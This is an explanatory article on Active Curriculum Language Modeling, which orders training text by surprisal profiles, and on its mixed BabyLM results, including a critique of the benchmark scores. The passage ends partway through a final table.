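# Letting a language model choose its training order by surprisal, and whether data order matters

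## What does it mean for a language model to choose what it learns next?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A chatbot writes by repeatedly drawing a word from these probabilities. Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text such as books, web pages and transcripts. In later stages, such as fine-tuning, developers adapt the pretrained model to particular jobs.

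A language model is pretrained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to each token in it. The lower the probability, the higher the penalty, or loss. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the loss on that batch. One full pass through the training text is an epoch. Researchers usually shuffle the text, so a single batch may contain film subtitles, an encyclopedia entry and a bedtime story. Each batch then looks roughly like the corpus as a whole, which keeps the parameters from shifting sharply toward whatever kind of text came last.

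A language model "chooses" what it learns next only in the sense that a training program uses the model's loss to select the next text. The program can measure a partly trained model's loss on any text, including text it has not yet trained on, and compare many candidates. Random ordering ignores this information. People write the selection rule, such as "take the text with the highest loss", and the model's predictions determine the losses. *A surprisal oracle for active curriculum language modeling* (Hong, Loáiciga and Sayeed, 2023) introduced a method of this kind, called Active Curriculum Language Modeling (ACLM).

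### Surprisal and perplexity

The number that steers the choice in ACLM is surprisal. For a single token,

s = −log2 P(token | context).

In a model that processes text from left to right, the context is everything before the token. A masked model, which learns by filling in blanks, also uses the text after it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero.

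If a model gives the successive tokens in "The dog yodelled" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/1024, their surprisals are 1, 3 and 10 bits. These add up to 14 bits, which is also the surprisal of the whole sentence, because the probabilities multiply to 1/16,384, or 2 to the power −14. The average is 14/3, or about 4.67 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, about 25.4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among about 25 tokens. Training software mostly uses natural logarithms, which make the average 3.23 but leave the perplexity unchanged.

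A text's training loss is its average surprisal per token. Perplexity increases with that average, so ranking texts by loss, average surprisal or perplexity gives the same order.

Because perplexity depends only on average surprisal, it hides how difficulty is spread across a sentence. A sentence whose three tokens each have a surprisal of 4.67 bits has the same perplexity as the one about the yodelling dog, where nearly all the difficulty is in one word. A method that compares whole lists of surprisals, as ACLM does, can distinguish them. Surprisal also depends on the model and changes as it trains. "Yodelled" may have a surprisal of 10 bits early in training and 5 bits later, so a ranking by surprisal becomes outdated, and refreshing it takes computing time.

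Psycholinguists also use surprisal to study how people read. Readers spend longer on words with higher surprisal, and Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, score models partly on how well the models' surprisals correlate with human reading times. Inspired by this literature, Hong and colleagues imagine a learner that seeks out the kinds of language it has mastered least, and they use surprisal as a proxy for how much it has left to learn.

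### Curriculum learning and active learning

ACLM combines two older ideas. One is curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio, Jérôme Louradour, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston set out in 2009. It means training on examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard, as lessons are ordered in school. Jeffrey Elman had made a similar case for "starting small" in the 1990s. Most curricula are planned by a person, who picks a measure of difficulty, commonly sentence length or word rarity, and sorts the text before training begins. In a dynamic curriculum, the order changes during training depending on the state of the model.

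Active learning, which David Cohn, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan gave a statistical basis in 1996, grew out of a shortage of labels. Suppose a company has 100,000 customer reviews and can afford to have people mark 2,000 of them as positive or negative. It could pick the 2,000 at random or use an active learner, which trains on a small labeled batch, measures how unsure it is about each remaining review, sends the least certain ones to the annotators, retrains, and repeats until the money runs out. Large neural networks are often poor at estimating their own uncertainty, and selecting by uncertainty tends to favor unusual examples. Hong and colleagues use a curriculum partly to counter that tendency.

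Curriculum learning and active learning order data in nearly opposite ways, since a curriculum typically starts with easy examples and an active learner typically selects the ones it finds hardest.

Language modelling needs no annotator, so active learning can't help by saving on labels. Hong, Loáiciga and Sayeed (2024) write in *A surprisal oracle for when every layer counts* that "the label is a word we already have in the text". If "yodelled" is hidden from the model, for example, the right answer is still in the corpus. This is called self-supervised learning. In the review example, the text was nearly free and the labels were expensive, so a clever choice of 2,000 reviews bought more information for the same wages. In pretraining, every passage comes with its labels, and a model that will get through the whole corpus anyway gains no extra information from a clever order. It might still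 learn faster or reach a better final state from the same material.

A classifier makes one decision about each review, so its uncertainty is one number, but a language model makes a separate prediction for every token of a sentence, most of them with low probability. Someone has to choose how to combine these predictions into a single score before ranking the sentences.

### Order, selection and repetition

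"Data order" in this literature often covers three separate things: the order of the passages, how often each is repeated, and which are included. Suppose a corpus has four passages, A to D, and there is enough computing time to train on eight passages. Switching from A B C D A B C D to D C B A D C B A changes only the order, since each passage still appears twice. Training on A A A A B B C D changes the repetition, since A now appears four times as often as C. Leaving out D is selection, and with a fixed budget it also changes the repetition, because other passages must fill D's two slots.

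An active-learning loop can change the order of the training text, how often the model sees each passage, and which passages it sees at all. Suppose a model trains for an epoch on one chunk of text, adds a second chunk and trains for an epoch on both, then adds a third and trains for an epoch on all three. It has now seen the first chunk three times, the second twice and the third once. If it beats a model trained on shuffled text, the cause could be the order, the extra practice on the first chunk, or, if training stopped before the pool of unused text was empty, the absence of the remaining text. A clean test of order would give both models the same passages the same number of times and vary only the sequence. It would also need to control batch size. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that at a fixed budget of words, larger batches can mean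 fewer updates to the parameters.

In their report on small models that an autonomous AI research system developed, Yang and colleagues also distinguish three ways to use a word budget. Repeating a passage can consolidate a pattern, rewording it varies the expression, and adding a new passage widens the coverage. They see no reason to treat these as interchangeable. They give the example of a story in which a key moves from a drawer to a box. A model that has only learned to associate keys with drawers will predict many ordinary sentences well but still get the key's location wrong.

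The effect of choosing the training order also depends on how many times the model goes through its text, so a result from single-pass training is weak evidence about training with many passes. Large commercial models train on trillions of words, and a run may go through most of its text only once. Order then determines how far along the model is when it reaches a given passage, and how much later training can overwrite what it learned there. Candidate text is plentiful, so choosing mostly means discarding text. A model that makes ten passes over 10 million words has little text to spare, and if a hard passage comes too early, the model will see it nine more times. Surprisal also becomes harder to interpret with repetition. By the fifth pass, a low value may mean that the model remembers that passage, not that it has learned a skill that would carry over to new sentences.

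### BabyLM and its rules

The ACLM experiments belong to the second setting. Hong and colleagues built ACLM as an entry to BabyLM, a yearly contest begun in 2023 in which entrants train models on about as much language as a child meets. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children encounter some 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million for the main track, Strict. The smaller track, Strict-Small, allows 10 million words, about what a child gets in the first two to five years. BERT, a 2018 model that is small by later standards, trained on over 3 billion words. More than half of the first BabyLM corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and talk directed at children.

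BabyLM entrants may now use their own text within the size limit, and some have moved far from child-directed speech. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the winner of the second edition mixed the official corpus with two outside collections in equal parts, so only about 10% of its training text was child-directed speech. Two BabyLM entries can therefore differ in their data as well as their method, so a gap between their leaderboard scores doesn't test the effect of data order.

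For two years the BabyLM organisers limited only the size of the corpus. Repeated epochs did not count as additional text, partly on the ground that people also replay what they have heard in memory. Bazin and colleagues complain that the organisers did not justify this assumption. In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, and the computation went largely into more epochs. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) therefore capped the total number of words a model may train on, including repeats, at 100 million for Strict-Small and 1 billion for Strict, which in most cases comes to ten epochs. The organisers introduced the cap because children do not hear the same input dozens of times and because teams with more hardware had an advantage. They count words because "what counts as an epoch may differ across submissions". In active learning, for example,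 the training set can grow during training. Bazin and colleagues note that ten passes is still generous compared with what children get, since an infant hears each sentence once.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word cap for the contest's fourth edition and again sets no limit on computation, which is harder to measure than words. Entrants may therefore run a model over unused text to score it, even though this takes more computing time than a random shuffle. They must also submit snapshots of the model every million words up to 10 million, and at wider intervals after that, so one can compare both how fast models learn and how they perform at the end.

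### The tests and what guessing scores

Loss on unseen text measures how well a model predicts. BabyLM also uses tests of grammar, knowledge and comprehension. A score on any of these tests means little unless it is compared with the score that guessing would get.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model scores a point if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the strongest of the four models in the original study, scored 81.5%, and a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2%. Some linguists object that comparing two sentences is easier than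 judging one on its own, which people can do.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests basic social, physical and spatial knowledge with 4,374 items, each with two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The targets put the piano on Ali's right or on Ali's left. The model has to assign each target a higher probability after the context that fits it. Getting both right earns a full point and getting one right earns half, so a model that ignores the context still scores 50%. People scored 95%, and the best of the 20 models in the study scored 80%. BabyLM models in 2025 stayed below 60% throughout training, close to the 50% baseline.

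Entity tracking measures whether a model can keep track of changes described in a text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which the text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives 1 to 12 operations that move things around, and the model must state what each box holds. Tiny models are bad at writing out answers, so the BabyLM organisers turned the task into a choice among five continuations. Chance is therefore 20%, and a score of 30%, which would be very poor on BLiMP, is a modest success here. Ten leading Strict-Small entries on the public leaderboard in September 2026 scored between 16.6% and 29.4%, so at least one was below chance.

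These three tests use the pretrained model as it is. GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, involves fine-tuning, in which the model first trains on labelled examples of each task. BabyLM now uses seven tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, with at most 10,000 training examples each. The tasks have no single chance level, because one has three possible answers and others have two, some use accuracy and some use F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), and the answers are not always balanced. In the GLUE task that asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing, 68% of the pairs do, so a program that always answers yes gets 68% accuracy and an F1 of 81%. An average GLUE score of 63 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the same model after training in random order.

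## How does a model pick its next training examples by surprisal?

ACLM divides the training text into an active set, which the model is training on, and a pool, which it has not yet seen. After each round of training, the training program measures surprisal, uses it to pick some text from the pool, and moves that text into the active set.

### One round of ACLM

An untrained model gives nearly every token the same tiny probability, so its surprisals carry no information about which text is hard. The program therefore fills the first active set at random and trains the model on it for a few epochs. It also computes a surprisal profile for every passage in the pool. Then it repeats four steps:

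1. Measure the model's average surprisal on each passage in the active set, and take the passage with the highest average as the query example.
2. Compare the query example's surprisal profile with the profile of every passage in the pool, and find the k passages with the closest profiles (a "k-nearest-neighbours" search).
3. Move those k passages from the pool into the active set.
4. Train the model on the active set for a few more epochs.

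In the first version, Hong and colleagues started with 100,000 sentences and added 50,000 per round. They tried one to five epochs per round, and five worked best. Each run stopped after a set number of rounds.

In step 1, the program looks for difficult sentences only in text the model has already trained on, not in the pool. A sentence that is still surprising after several epochs is a sign that the model has failed to learn something, so the program fetches similar text from the pool next.

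The passages it fetches can differ in topic from the query example. A profile is just a list of numbers, so a sentence about tax law and a sentence about dogs can have identical profiles. Hong and colleagues hypothesise that a learner pays attention to items with a similar pattern of uncertainty, even when the words differ in part of speech or meaning. The latest version, described in Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed's *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method* (2025), also matches passages by their patterns of uncertainty rather than by meaning.

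### A worked example

Suppose the active set contains three sentences, and the model's surprisals for their words, in bits, are:

- "She went home": 3, 2, 1 (average 2)
- "We like soup": 3, 4, 5 (average 4)
- "The dog yodelled": 1, 3, 10 (average 4.67)

"The dog yodelled" has the highest average, so it becomes the query example. The program may take two of the four sentences in the pool (k = 2). It measures the distance between two profiles by subtracting them number by number, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. "The nurse abseiled" has the profile 1, 4, 11, which differs from the query's by 0, 1 and 1, so its distance is the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

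| Pool sentence | Profile | Average | Distance from query | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse abseiled | 1, 4, 11 | 5.33 | 1.4 | Yes |
| My uncle genuflected | 2, 3, 12 | 5.67 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Most ships leak | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 7.5 | No |
| Dogs sometimes yodel | 9, 7, 8 | 8.00 | 9.2 | No |

ACLM ranks "Dogs sometimes yodel" last because all three of its words are hard, while only the last word of the query is. An ordinary active learner would rank the pool by average surprisal and pick that sentence first. A search by topic would also pick it first. ACLM also passes over "Most ships leak", which has the same average surprisal as the query, because its difficulty is spread evenly across its words.

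Both chosen sentences have an easy opening followed by a rare verb. Practice on "abseiled" and "genuflected" might help with "yodelled", since all three are past-tense verbs in the same position. But a profile can't be used to tell a rare verb from a rare noun, a foreign word or a typo. "He ate jackfruit" or "The dog brked" could have the same three numbers, and it is much less clear what the model would gain from training on them.

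The method also depends heavily on one query sentence, which determined the next 50,000 in the 2023 setup. The four steps allow the same sentence to be the query again in the next round. A sentence that the model never learns to predict, perhaps because it is garbled, may keep the highest average surprisal for many rounds, and the program will keep taking the next 50,000 sentences closest to the same profile. Fysikoudi and colleagues suggest clustering the profiles first and searching around the centre of the nearest cluster, which would make the choice depend less on one odd sentence.

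### Why start from text the model has already seen?

Standard active learning scores the unused data directly. Hong and colleagues avoid this for a cognitive reason. They treat the pool as everything a learner will meet over its lifetime, and no child can work out in advance how hard all of it will be. A learner can use its own experience, though, so the program finds the model's weak spot in the data it has already trained on, then uses the surprisal profile to guess which unseen text is likely to be hard in the same way.

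In their 2024 paper, Hong and colleagues add a broader motivation, which is that children take an active part in learning language, while the best small models learn passively from whatever text comes next. Those models score well because of adjustments to what they call the "training math", which offer limited insight into how children manage with so little language. They propose that for every successful passive method, some schedule of the training text is more like human learning, performs better, or both. Fysikoudi and colleagues make a related case for persisting with ACLM after two years of uncompetitive results. They argue that purely technical improvements will always be the easiest way to gain points in the contest but will eventually run out.

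The cognitive argument only partly fits the algorithm. In 2023 a simple word-counting model scored every sentence in the pool before training began, and from 2024 the language model itself scored the whole pool after every round, neither of which a child can do. Bazin and colleagues note that model-driven curricula in general may not be biologically or psychologically plausible, even where they substantially affect learning.

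Scoring the pool also weakens the reason for using the profile search. Once the program has run the model over every passage in the pool, it could simply select those with the highest average surprisal. Comparing that rule with the profile search would show whether profiles add anything, but none of the three ACLM papers includes this comparison.

ACLM is partly named after active curriculum learning, a method that Borna Jafarpour and colleagues introduced in 2021 for tasks in which people label the data. Their program scores each unlabelled sentence on the model's uncertainty and on a difficulty measure that a person has chosen, such as sentence length. It adds the two scores with fixed weights and sends the sentences with the highest totals to annotators. Suppose the weights are 1 for uncertainty and 0.5 for difficulty. A sentence with an uncertainty of 0.9 and a difficulty score of 0.2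 gets a total of 1.0. A sentence with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 gets 1.05, so annotators see it first even though the model is more certain about it.

Hong and colleagues replaced the sum with two steps. Their method first chooses a query example by uncertainty, then chooses new text by its similarity to that example. They also dropped the annotators and the human difficulty measure. In active learning, the "oracle" is whoever supplies the labels, but the "surprisal oracle" in the titles of the first two ACLM papers is the profile search, which supplies more text.

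### Three versions

The 2023 version used RoBERTa, a masked model, and took its surprisal profiles from a trigram model. A trigram model estimates the probability of a token from the two before it, by counting how often the three occur together in the corpus. This takes very little compute, and the program did it only once. Sentences vary in length, so Hong and colleagues used an image-resizing function to stretch or shrink each list of surprisals to seven numbers. They picked seven arbitrarily, as a number small enough for all the profiles to fit in memory, and later found that sentences in the corpus averaged seven tokens.

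RoBERTa therefore determined which sentence was hardest, but the trigram model determined where in the sentence the difficulty lay, and the two could disagree. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", five words earlier. A trigram model uses only "old cabinet" to predict "are", so it may assign the plural verb a high surprisal when RoBERTa does not. Plain counting also gives misleading results for rare phrases. If "dog yodelled" occurs once in the corpus, followed by "softly", the trigram model gives "softly" a probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero, so an unusual phrase looks perfectly predictable.

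Hong and colleagues saw the fixed profiles as the method's obvious weakness, comparing them to a person whose ideas about what is worth learning from never change. In 2024 they switched to ELC-BERT, the most successful model in the first BabyLM contest, and used it to recompute the profiles of the whole pool after every round. Like ELC-BERT's designers, they also split the text into chunks of 128 tokens instead of sentences. They tried profiles of 7, 32, 64 and 128 numbers, where 128 means one number per token with no resizing. The test scores hardly depended on profile length. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 and 2024 results are not comparable, because the base model changed along with the selection method.

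Fysikoudi and colleagues built the 2025 version on GPT-BERT, which won the second contest. *GPT or BERT* (2024) introduced this hybrid, which trains partly as a left-to-right model and partly as a masked one. A trigram model again computes the first profiles, and the language model recomputes them in later rounds.

| Version | Base model | Unit of text | Source of the profiles | Numbers per profile |
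|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RoBERTa | Sentence | Trigram model, once | 7 |
| 2024 | ELC-BERT | 128 tokens | The model itself, every round | 7, 32, 64 or 128 |
| 2025 | GPT-BERT | Mostly 128 tokens | Trigram model at first, then the model itself | One per token |

With a hybrid model, the surprisal of a word depends on whether the model predicts left to right or with masking. In "The dog barked", a left-to-right model must predict "dog" from "The" alone, and might give it 7 bits. A masked model also has "barked", which makes "dog" easier to predict, so it might give it perhaps 1 bit. The same sentence therefore gets two different surprisal profiles, which can lead to different neighbours. Fysikoudi and colleagues define the context as whatever text is available to the language model in use.

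They describe ACLM as a wrapper that should fit around any language model, but moving it to a new one took them considerable work. They ran GPT-BERT on different chips from the ones its designers used, and in some settings each processor went through the data on its own instead of sharing it. They think it highly plausible that this affected their results.

### What a profile leaves out

Resizing every sentence to seven numbers discards its length. "The dog yodelled" becomes a rising curve of seven values, and a 30-word sentence that gets steadily harder to predict becomes almost the same curve. Shrinking also blurs detail. In a 14-token sentence, each of the seven numbers covers roughly two tokens, so neighbouring surprisals of 1 and 10 come out as about 5.5, and so do 5 and 6. Hong and colleagues thought it implausible that long and short sentences produce uncertainty in the same way, and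 suggested grouping sentences by length and searching within each group.

Equal chunks of 128 tokens remove the problem of length but create a problem of alignment. The program compares two profiles position by position, so the same pattern shifted by one token can look like a poor match. For example, a stretch of text that alternates easy and hard words might have surprisals of 1, 8, 1, 8. Another stretch with the same rhythm starting one word later has 8, 1, 8, 1, and the distance between them is 14. A flat stretch of 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 has no rhythm, yet its distance from the first is only 7. Sentences can start anywhere in a chunk, so chunks are rarely aligned.

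Reducing the profile to seven numbers hides the misalignment, because each number summarises about 18 tokens. But it also hides any single hard word. The profile then shows only that one part of the chunk is harder than another, which is close to the plain average that profiles were meant to improve on. This may be one reason why the length of the profile made so little difference in 2024. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the chunks all being the same length, and they expect the choice of profile length to matter more if sentences of varying length are used again.

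### What does rescoring cost?

In each round of selection, the program runs the model over the entire pool to recompute profiles and over the active set to find the query example. Together, these take one pass over the whole corpus. If the corpus is split into 20 equal parts, with one part in the first active set and one more added each round, the program makes 19 selections and therefore 19 passes.

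As a rule of thumb, a scoring pass takes about a third of the computation of a training pass, because the program doesn't have to work out how to adjust the parameters. The 19 scoring passes would then take about as much computation as six training passes, which adds about 60% to a BabyLM run that uses its full allowance of ten. *Guided by Surprisal*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg on the 2025 version, describes the models as computationally efficient. They are small, with about 31 million parameters in the best one, but choosing their training text adds to the computation.

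Scoring can take much more compute with a masked model. A left-to-right model produces all 128 surprisals of a chunk in one pass. A masked model gives a true surprisal only for a hidden token, so scoring each token with all the others visible takes 128 passes. Hiding several tokens at once is faster but gives each prediction less context.

### Early choices get the most practice

If text enters the active set and never leaves, the model trains on the earliest text in every round. With the same 20 parts, one added per round for 20 rounds, and five epochs per round, the model trains 100 times on the first part, 50 times on the part added in round 11, and 5 times on the last part. The average is 52.5. The first five parts get 43% of the training and the last five get 7%, though each group is a quarter of the text.

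The program picks the first part of the training text at random, before it has any surprisal scores to use. The model trains most on this random text and least on the text the program selects late in training, when the model's estimates should be at their best. Because of this uneven practice, comparing such a run with ordinary shuffled training is not a clean test of order.

Some text may never enter the active set. The small BabyLM corpus has about 10 million words, or at least 1.4 million sentences at seven tokens per sentence. A 20-round run that starts with 100,000 sentences and adds 50,000 per round would reach 1.05 million, leaving about a quarter of the corpus unused.

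All of this depends on whether the active set grows, and the evidence is clear that it does in the first two versions. In 2023 Hong and colleagues wrote that the neighbours are "added to the training set", and in 2024 they described the learner as adding to its dataset round by round. The README that asayeed (Asad Sayeed's account on the code-hosting site GitHub) published in the *ActiveBaby* code repository also gives the step as "add to Initial", where Initial is the starting set, followed by more training on it. The README is a plan for the first contest and differs in places from what the team ran. For example, it lists a different base model and several query sentences per round instead of one.

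The 2025 description is less clear. Fysikoudi and colleagues write that the neighbours "become the training subset" for the next round, which suggests that the new text replaces the old. But their pseudocode, adapted from the 2024 paper, uses "ActiveSet.update", and in Python, updating a set adds new members and keeps the old ones. The set probably still grows, but the README doesn't confirm this because it predates this version.

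Whether new text replaces the old or is added to it matters more in 2025 than before, because BabyLM now limits training to about ten passes over the corpus. If new text replaces old, 20 rounds of five epochs use only five passes, but the model may forget text it never sees again. If the set grows, the same schedule needs 52.5 passes, more than five times the limit. At five epochs per round, a growing set that ends up covering the whole corpus can have at most three rounds, and the model sees the three parts 15, 10 and 5 times. Since the first part is random, the model would choose text by surprisal only twice. One epoch per round allows 19 rounds and 18 choices, but the model sees the first part 19 times and the last part once.

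## Does surprisal-guided order beat ordinary training?

Surprisal-guided order has not reliably beaten ordinary training so far. In each of three BabyLM contests, ACLM's designers compared it with an ordinarily trained model of the same kind. ACLM lost in 2023, won in 2024 on scores that are open to serious doubt, and roughly tied in 2025.

A fair comparison matches the architecture, batch size and amount of training. It also needs several runs of each model, because the starting parameters are random and two runs of the same recipe end with somewhat different scores. All three ACLM papers give one score per setting and no measure of spread, so the only way to judge the role of luck is to look at how much scores differ between similar settings.

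### 2023: steadier, but behind

The ordinary models in 2023 were RoBERTas that trained on the whole small corpus at once. The ACLM models used the same architecture and batch size. One trained for one epoch per round and the other for five.

The single-epoch model did worse than the better ordinarily trained model on 11 of the 12 grammatical categories in BLiMP, averaging 54.3% against 71.8%. On agreement between determiners and nouns ("this cat", not "this cats"), it scored 55.5% against 95.7%. The gap was smaller after fine-tuning on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, where it averaged 64.7 against 67.9.

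Hong and colleagues report a clear gain from five epochs per round, but their published scores for that model are not usable. The scores include 100% on a GLUE task where the team's other models scored 65 to 70%, and 0% on a control task where every other model scored above 93%. The column of numbers is probably misaligned with its labels. Hong and colleagues call the overall result modest compared with equivalent systems that had full access to the data. A year later they placed the entry in the middle of the field, behind a baseline BERT model.

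The encouraging result in the 2023 work comes from learning curves over 20 checkpoints (snapshots of the model during training). The five-epoch ACLM model improved more steadily than the ordinary one on determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement, and to a lesser degree on agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because almost every sentence contains an example of correct agreement. The two models' curves looked alike in most other categories.

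The exception was island effects, where ACLM's accuracy tended to fall as training went on. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't move out of, which is why "What did Ann read before she left?" is fine and "What did Ann yawn before she read?" is not.

The plot for subject-verb agreement covers only about 50 to 54%, but the results table gives the ordinary model 79.3% on the same category. The curves and the table can't both describe that model at the end of training, so the steadiness of the curves is weak evidence.

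Hong and colleagues also ran a version of ACLM that picked its query sentence at random. This is a better control than ordinary training because the active set still grows round by round, and the two versions differ only in whether they use surprisal. The surprisal-guided model ended close to the random one, though they say the surprisal-guided model learned faster. They did not repeat this control in 2024 or 2025.

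### 2024: gains over a weakened model

In 2024, ACLM beat ordinary training on nearly every test. Hong and colleagues trained two ordinary ELC-BERTs, with batch sizes of 32 and 512, and four ACLM versions that differed only in the length of the surprisal profile. "Filtered" BLiMP leaves out test sentences with words that rarely occur in the BabyLM corpora.

| Model | Filtered BLiMP | EWoK | GLUE |
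|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batches of 32 | 47.9 | 65.2 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary, batches of 512 | 49.1 | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| ACLM, 7 numbers per profile | 51.3 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| ACLM, 32 numbers | 50.7 | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| ACLM, 64 numbers | 51.1 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| ACLM, 128 numbers | 51.8 | 72.1 | 63.5 |
| Original ELC-BERT (2023) | 80.5 | – | 75.3 |

All six of Hong and colleagues' models score within about two points of 50% on BLiMP, which is what guessing would give. The researchers take ACLM's consistent lead as a sign that it is having an effect, but a move from 48% to 51% is not evidence that a model knows more grammar.

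The original ELC-BERT scored 80.5% on BLiMP, so something went badly wrong even in the ordinary runs, which didn't use ACLM. The original used batches of about 8,000, which the team couldn't run. They used much smaller batches and partly compensated with gradient accumulation, which means adding up the adjustments from several small batches before changing the parameters. They suspect that the smaller batches caused the drop, but admit that it is hard to see how batch size would affect grammar.

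Training time may matter more. *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture* (Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed, 2025) found that ELC-BERT's advantage mostly disappears without its longer training. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the same study found that smaller effective batches improved BLiMP scores. Whatever the cause, the model compared with ACLM in the 2024 experiment had barely learned grammar, and a method that helps such a model may not help a properly trained one.

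The GLUE result is the most believable gain of the three. The ACLM runs average 64.7 and the ordinary runs 62.2. But the worst ACLM run beats the best ordinary run by only 0.1, and the two ordinary runs differ by 2.4, about as much as the two averages do. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully analyze statistical significance and that some differences are rather small.

### The EWoK scores and the tie problem

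The largest gain, about five to seven points, was on EWoK, and Hong and colleagues based their explanation of ACLM's benefits on it. But that year's official results cast doubt on the scores.

Many teams with masked models reported EWoK scores of 60 to 70%, which Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) traced in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* to a default in the evaluation software. When a model gave both options the same probability, the software counted the first as the model's answer, and the first evidently tended to be correct. When the organisers made the software break ties at random, most models dropped to between 50 and 60%. The best verified score in the contest was 58.4%, from a model trained on ten times as much text as ACLM.

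Hu and colleagues don't name ACLM, but ELC-BERT is a masked model, and all six scores that Hong and colleagues report are well above 58.4%. Suppose a model ties on some items, which count as correct by default, and guesses on the rest. A score of 65% would then mean that it tied on 30% of the items, and 72% that it tied on 44%. In that case, ACLM's lead would come from tying more often. A tie in EWoK suggests that changing the context didn't change the model's prediction, so the model with the higher score could even be the one that ignores context more.

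Rescoring the 2024 models would confirm or refute this inference. The 2025 results also support it. By then the organisers had rewritten the evaluation software from scratch, and every ACLM model scored about 50% on EWoK.

### 2025: a tie when the settings match

Fysikoudi and colleagues tried 19 settings of ACLM on GPT-BERT with the highest-surprisal query, varying four things:

- the tokenizer, which is the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000;
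- the batch size, 64 or 256;
- the length of the text chunks;
- the ratio between GPT-BERT's two training objectives, left-to-right prediction and masking.

They trained only three ordinary GPT-BERTs, one for each ratio, all with the largest vocabulary and batches of 256. That leaves three pairs with matching settings.

| Ratio | Training | GLUE | BLiMP | EWoK | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
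| 1:1 | ACLM | 61.5 | 52.8 | 49.9 | 16.5 |
| 1:1 | Ordinary | 62.1 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 16.0 |
| 1:3 | ACLM | 61.6 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 13.2 |
| 1:3 | Ordinary | 60.7 | 55.3 | 50.1 | 12.7 |
| 1:7 | ACLM | 61.5 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 11.8 |
| 1:7 | Ordinary | 61.3 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 12.6 |

On GLUE, ACLM scores higher than the ordinary model in two of the three pairs and lower in the third. On BLiMP, the ordinary models score higher in all three pairs, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. On entity tracking, every model scores below the 20% expected from guessing.

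The GLUE differences are too small to mean much, partly because some of the tasks have very few test items. Hu and colleagues list 52 for the Winograd task, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and 139 for a task on whether one sentence follows from another. The 2025 scores are consistent with these sizes. The Winograd scores, for example, move in steps of 1.9 points, or one item in 52, so a single answer shifts the seven-task average by almost 0.3 points. Based on the test sizes, the standard error of that average is roughly 1.2 points, before counting any variation between training runs. The three gaps are only 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 points. Most of the 0.9-point gap comes from a single reading-comprehension task, where ACLM scored 65.0 and the ordinary model 60.4.

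### Nineteen tries against three

Fysikoudi and colleagues nevertheless write that ACLM outperforms their baseline in every category except BLiMP and one test of past-tense forms. This doesn't hold for the matched pairs. It is closer to true if one compares the best of the ACLM models with the ordinary ones, but that comparison favors ACLM because its models had the benefit of a search over settings.

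Entity tracking is the clearest case. At a 1:1 ratio with batches of 256, ACLM scored 16.5% with the 8,000-token vocabulary, 36.0% with 6,000 and 31.6% with 4,000. The method of choosing text was the same each time, so the increase came from the tokenizer, perhaps together with luck. Nobody trained an ordinary GPT-BERT with the smaller vocabularies, and its score might have risen just as much. Scores also varied widely between batch sizes. At a 1:3 ratio with the smallest vocabulary, ACLM scored 35.1% with batches of 256 and 12.2% with batches of 64.

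Testing more models also tends to produce a higher best score by chance. ACLM's GLUE averages across its 19 settings run from 59.6 to 62.5, with a mean of 61.5, while those of the three ordinary models run from 60.7 to 62.1, with a mean of 61.4. The best ACLM model leads the best ordinary one by 0.4. If all 22 scores were random draws from one normal distribution with the same spread as the ACLM scores, the best of 19 would beat the best of three by about 0.75 on average, so ACLM's lead is smaller than the extra tries alone would be expected to give.

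### What the organisers measured

The official 2024 report gives detailed scores only for the leading entries, and ACLM is not among them. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues listed one ACLM model next to the official baselines. They combined the tests into one score for language tasks and another for human-likeness, which covers measures such as reading times.

| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
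|---|---|---|---|
| ACLM (6,000-token vocabulary) | 50.3 | 21.5 | 35.9 |
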